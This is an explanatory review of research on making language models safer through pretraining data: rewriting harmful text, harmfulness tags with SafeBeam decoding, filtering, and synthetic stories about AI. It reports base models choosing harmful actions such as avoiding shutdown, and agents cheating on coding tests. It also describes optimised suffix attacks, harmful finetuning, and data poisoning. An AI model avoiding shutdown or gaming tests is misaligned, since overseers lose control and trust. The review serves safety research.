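Finetuning a language model on harmless data, such as school mathematics, can accidentally weaken the refusals it learned in post-training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) argued that post-training mostly hides harmful behaviour the model has already learned, so they changed the pretraining text instead. Sam is an equal first author with Maini and Goyal.

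### Preparing the text

The researchers first scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample and gave a short reason for each score. Two cheaper scorers covered the rest: a 7-billion-parameter language model given the same instructions, and a small classifier trained on scored examples. Each text got the higher of the two scores, which catches more harmful text but raises more false alarms. Some errors were strange, such as when a Llama model the researchers also tried gave a 4 to an article about robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and possible radiation exposure.

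Text that scored 0 needed no changes. A Llama model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining the harm. The researchers call this step recontextualization. One original was a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, with a caption and an invitation to comment. In the new version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what lynching was and the racism behind it. The researchers used 12 prompts, for formats ranging from podcasts to classroom lectures, to produce about 100 billion tokens.

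Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. The Llama model then turned these dialogues into moral-education texts, which make the same points in the style of an educational web page. This was meant to teach the model being pretrained the principle outside conversations too.

### The harmfulness tag and SafeBeam

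Last, the researchers added a harmfulness tag to the data, a special token that appears only in text scored as harmful. They inserted it at random positions, at a rate of 5% of the text's length. A model learns to predict the tag as it does words, so a high probability that the tag comes next is a warning that the text is turning harmful.

SafeBeam uses that warning while the model generates text. It is a form of beam search, a standard method that extends several possible continuations at once and keeps the most likely ones. After adding a token to each continuation, SafeBeam checks how likely the tag is to come next. It drops the half of the continuations with the highest tag probabilities and ranks the rest by likelihood as usual.

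Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked car, and the search keeps one candidate at each step. With invented numbers, the first step might look like this:

| First word of the answer | Likelihood | Chance that the tag comes next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smash | 40% | 30% | Dropped |
| Slide | 25% | 12% | Dropped |
| Call | 20% | 2% | Kept |
| Check | 10% | 1% | Passes the filter but is less likely than "Call" |

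Without the filter, the search would keep "Smash". With it, the answer begins with "Call", perhaps on the way to "Call a locksmith".

The filter only compares candidates with each other, so it would drop two of the four and keep the other two even if all four were harmless or all four were harmful. SafeBeam also protects a model only if the person running the model chooses to use SafeBeam, and anyone who has downloaded the model can switch to ordinary decoding.

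### Results after benign finetuning

Maini and colleagues tested the method on models with 1.7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Before any post-training, the rate was 44% for a model with standard pretraining and 11% for the safety-pretrained one.

All the models then went through similar post-training, which included safety examples, and all of them learned to refuse most harmful requests. Large differences appeared once the researchers had finetuned them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

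| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after benign finetuning |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Safe-only data (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safe-only data and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, plus the tag, with SafeBeam | about 8% |

Safe-only data did worse than raw web text. The researchers say this is because a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The gap is only five points, though, and another pretraining run might change it. The evidence for rewriting is stronger, since adding rewritten text to the safe-only data cut the rate by ten points. The researchers credit moral education with the largest gain, but their figures show that it cut the rate by 5.1 points, while refusal dialogues cut it by 8.5.

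They also tried adding the tag only in post-training, to a model with standard pretraining. Its attack success rate after benign finetuning was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model that had seen the tag in pretraining. Early tagging may not account for the whole difference, because the 30% model apparently also lacked the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, which had brought the rate down to 20.0% without any tag.

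The changes to the data did little to reduce the model's abilities. The model trained with all of them except the tag averaged 42.9% on nine standard benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for the model trained on raw web text. The researchers also tried 300 harmless requests that touched on sensitive topics, and safety pretraining did not make the model less helpful. In their introduction, though, they mention a modest downside from refusing too often.

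### When to start

*Safety Pretraining* used the altered data from the first token. Sam then led a follow-up study, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), to test whether a model should learn from safe text first, as children learn language and arithmetic before they learn about wars. The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. They began the safety interventions at the start (0%), after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never (100%, which means safe-only data throughout).

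The best start time depended on how the model chose its words:

| Test | Safest start with ordinary decoding | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After benign finetuning | about 20% | 0% |
| Optimised attacks | little difference | 20% or 60% |

The optimised attacks used the suffix method from Kolter's lab, with a separate suffix tuned to make each model begin its answer with "Sure". SafeBeam usually works best with an early start, but models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than models that started at 0% or never.

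Sam and colleagues suggest that SafeBeam benefits from an early start because the model has longer to learn what the tag means. This fits their finding that a simple classifier, applied to the models' internal activity, separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in models that had seen the tag from the beginning. For ordinary decoding, they hypothesize that a model needs a basic grasp of language before it can learn safety lessons deeply, and they leave this question to later work.

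Starting earlier also gives a model more safety data. A model that starts at 0% trains on the altered mixture for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 60% trains on it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but argue that timing must matter too, because more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. That doesn't settle the question, since safety could peak at an intermediate amount of safety data. A cleaner experiment would give every model the same safety data and vary only the timing.

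The study's error bands for attack success come from sampling each model's answers five times, not from repeating pretraining. Repeating it would have been expensive, since each run took 32 high-end chips six to seven days, but without repeats it is hard to know how much of the difference between start times is due to chance.

Starting early did not obviously harm general ability. The 0% model averaged 37.2% on seven benchmarks, and the safe-only model averaged 36.1%. Nearly all of that gap comes from TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, where the 0% model scored 12.7% and the safe-only model 6.0%. Rewriting may therefore have preserved facts that filtering loses, as its designers hoped.

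### The case for keeping some harmful text

On his page for prospective MATS fellows, Sam writes of growing evidence that keeping some harmful content in pretraining, instead of filtering it all out, can help a model reason about harms and become safer after post-training. He treats the limits of this approach as an open question.

The other projects he offers to supervise are on generating synthetic data for safety and on data poisoning. He worries that as synthetic text fills more of the pretraining corpus, attackers could poison it in subtler ways. This concern applies to his own methods, because one small Llama model rewrote the web text for *Safety Pretraining*, and a hidden flaw in that model could have spread through 100 billion tokens.

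"Keeping harmful text" can mean leaving it unchanged or rewriting it. Most of the gains in *Safety Pretraining* came with rewritten text and new lessons. Only the five-point gap between raw and safe-only data is direct evidence about leaving harmful text unchanged.

Better evidence on unaltered text comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic. One was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' output on one test, from 0 to 100:

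| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Finetuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Adding the 4chan text improved every treated model, although it made the untreated model worse. Li, Chen and colleagues think training on more toxic text gives a model a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which is then easier to suppress. In their steering tests, about 10% 4chan text worked best, and the benefit shrank with more.

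This supports Sam's view, with some limits. The improvement was small for finetuning on example answers, a very common form of post-training. Strong steering also made the model worse at predicting text in general, more so with 4chan data than without it. Most of the tests measured abusive language, which is a different problem from helping someone commit a crime. With strong steering, optimised attacks succeeded less often on the 4chan model than on the model trained without 4chan data (38.5% versus 46%), but the 4chan model did no better without strong steering (82% versus 80%).

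### Where filtering works

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that removing text can work well. They wanted a model that didn't know facts relevant to biological weapons, even after an attacker had tried to teach it. They filtered the pretraining data for 6.9-billion-parameter models, using a list of key terms and, in one version, a classifier for part of the data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of finetuning on 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times the resistance that post-training methods gave. The filtering did no visible harm to unrelated abilities.

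O'Brien and colleagues also tested two models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on raw text and one on filtered text. Filtering helped only slightly against finetuning attacks and made the model more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They proposed that filtering works against precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but does not work well against tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, which require no special knowledge.

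This distinction explains most of the apparent conflict. A model can refuse to discuss a pathogen because it recognises the danger, or fail to help because it doesn't know the answer. Rewriting helps a model recognise the danger, but it keeps the facts, which is a drawback if the facts themselves are dangerous. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would probably need more work for biological weapons and cybersecurity. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review Kolter co-authored, similarly distinguishes technical knowledge from simple tendencies. It also cites a case in which filtering failed to remove technical knowledge, so the details of the filter seem to matter.

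Filtering pretraining data also has limits as a defence. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, as a search tool might. Developers also filter for other reasons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data from a pretraining corpus.

### Unsafe behaviour from safe text

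Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Beyond Safe Data* that even after filtering or rewriting, a model can work out harmful answers from harmless text. They built an artificial world of drugs and their effects. Statements such as "drug B leads to heart failure" count as safe because patients need to know about side effects, but telling someone which drug to use to cause heart failure counts as harmful.

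The researchers removed every text of the harmful kind, but the model could still reverse the safe ones. It gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when an attacker wrote the first words of its reply, and 43.2% of the time after benign finetuning. When the researchers rewrote the harmful texts instead of removing them, the rates were 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome nearly eliminated the problem, but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

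These results are evidence against rewriting, but they come from a setting in which the harm consists of a single fact, and rewriting is meant to preserve facts. They are weaker evidence about requests whose harm doesn't depend on rare knowledge. The models were also tiny, with 135 million parameters.

Li, Tang and colleagues proposed adding safety reflections to the pretraining text. After each passage of up to about 100 words, a short note labels the passage safe or unsafe, and the text ends there if it is unsafe. They criticised the harmfulness tag because it is placed at random and can appear before the harmful passage. A model trained on such tags doesn't practise judging what it has just written, so it depends on SafeBeam.

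In their tests with 1.7-billion-parameter models, finetuning on harmful examples raised the attack success rate of the *Safety Pretraining* model to above 75%, or above 60% with SafeBeam, compared with 7% for the reflection model. The comparison somewhat favours the reflection model, because the researchers also prompted it to begin with a safety check. They also mixed a few of the original post-training examples into each model's finetuning data. An attacker with a downloaded copy could leave out both protections, and without them the reflection model's rate rose to 79.5%. Benign finetuning alone raised it from zero to about 21%.

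### Stories about AI

Pretraining text can also shape how a model behaves as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment in which 6.9-billion-parameter base models chose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. Models trained on ordinary web text chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI cut this to 31%. Adding synthetic stories about AI systems that behave well, without filtering anything out, cut it to 9%.

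Many of these stories describe an AI that considers a harmful action and rejects it, much as recontextualized text mentions a harm and explains it. Training on stories about badly behaved AI raised the base model's rate to 51%. But after post-training, that model behaved better than the one trained on ordinary web text. This fits Sam's idea that exposure to bad examples can make post-training more effective.

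The same experiment also tested adding the good stories only in the last 1% of base-model training. The rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the stories appeared throughout. If this holds for other kinds of safety data, developers could add that data to an existing base model without retraining it from scratch.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 post by Tomek Korbak and eight others, not including Sam, gives a reason for caution. The researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same stories during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and post-training. They trained a second copy on the stories about badly behaved AI and a third on neither set.

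The good stories improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions like those in the original experiment. On tasks in which the model acted as an agent, such as coding problems it could pass only by cheating, the three versions scored about the same on average. The post-training included no safety examples, so the experiment doesn't show how the stories would combine with ordinary safety training. It also didn't test rewritten web text, refusal dialogues or harmfulness tags.

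On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on bad stories did better than the one trained on good stories. Korbak and his co-authors had no firm explanation but suggested that reading about failures might help a model learn good behaviour later. They cited *Safety Pretraining* and the 4chan experiment as possible parallels.
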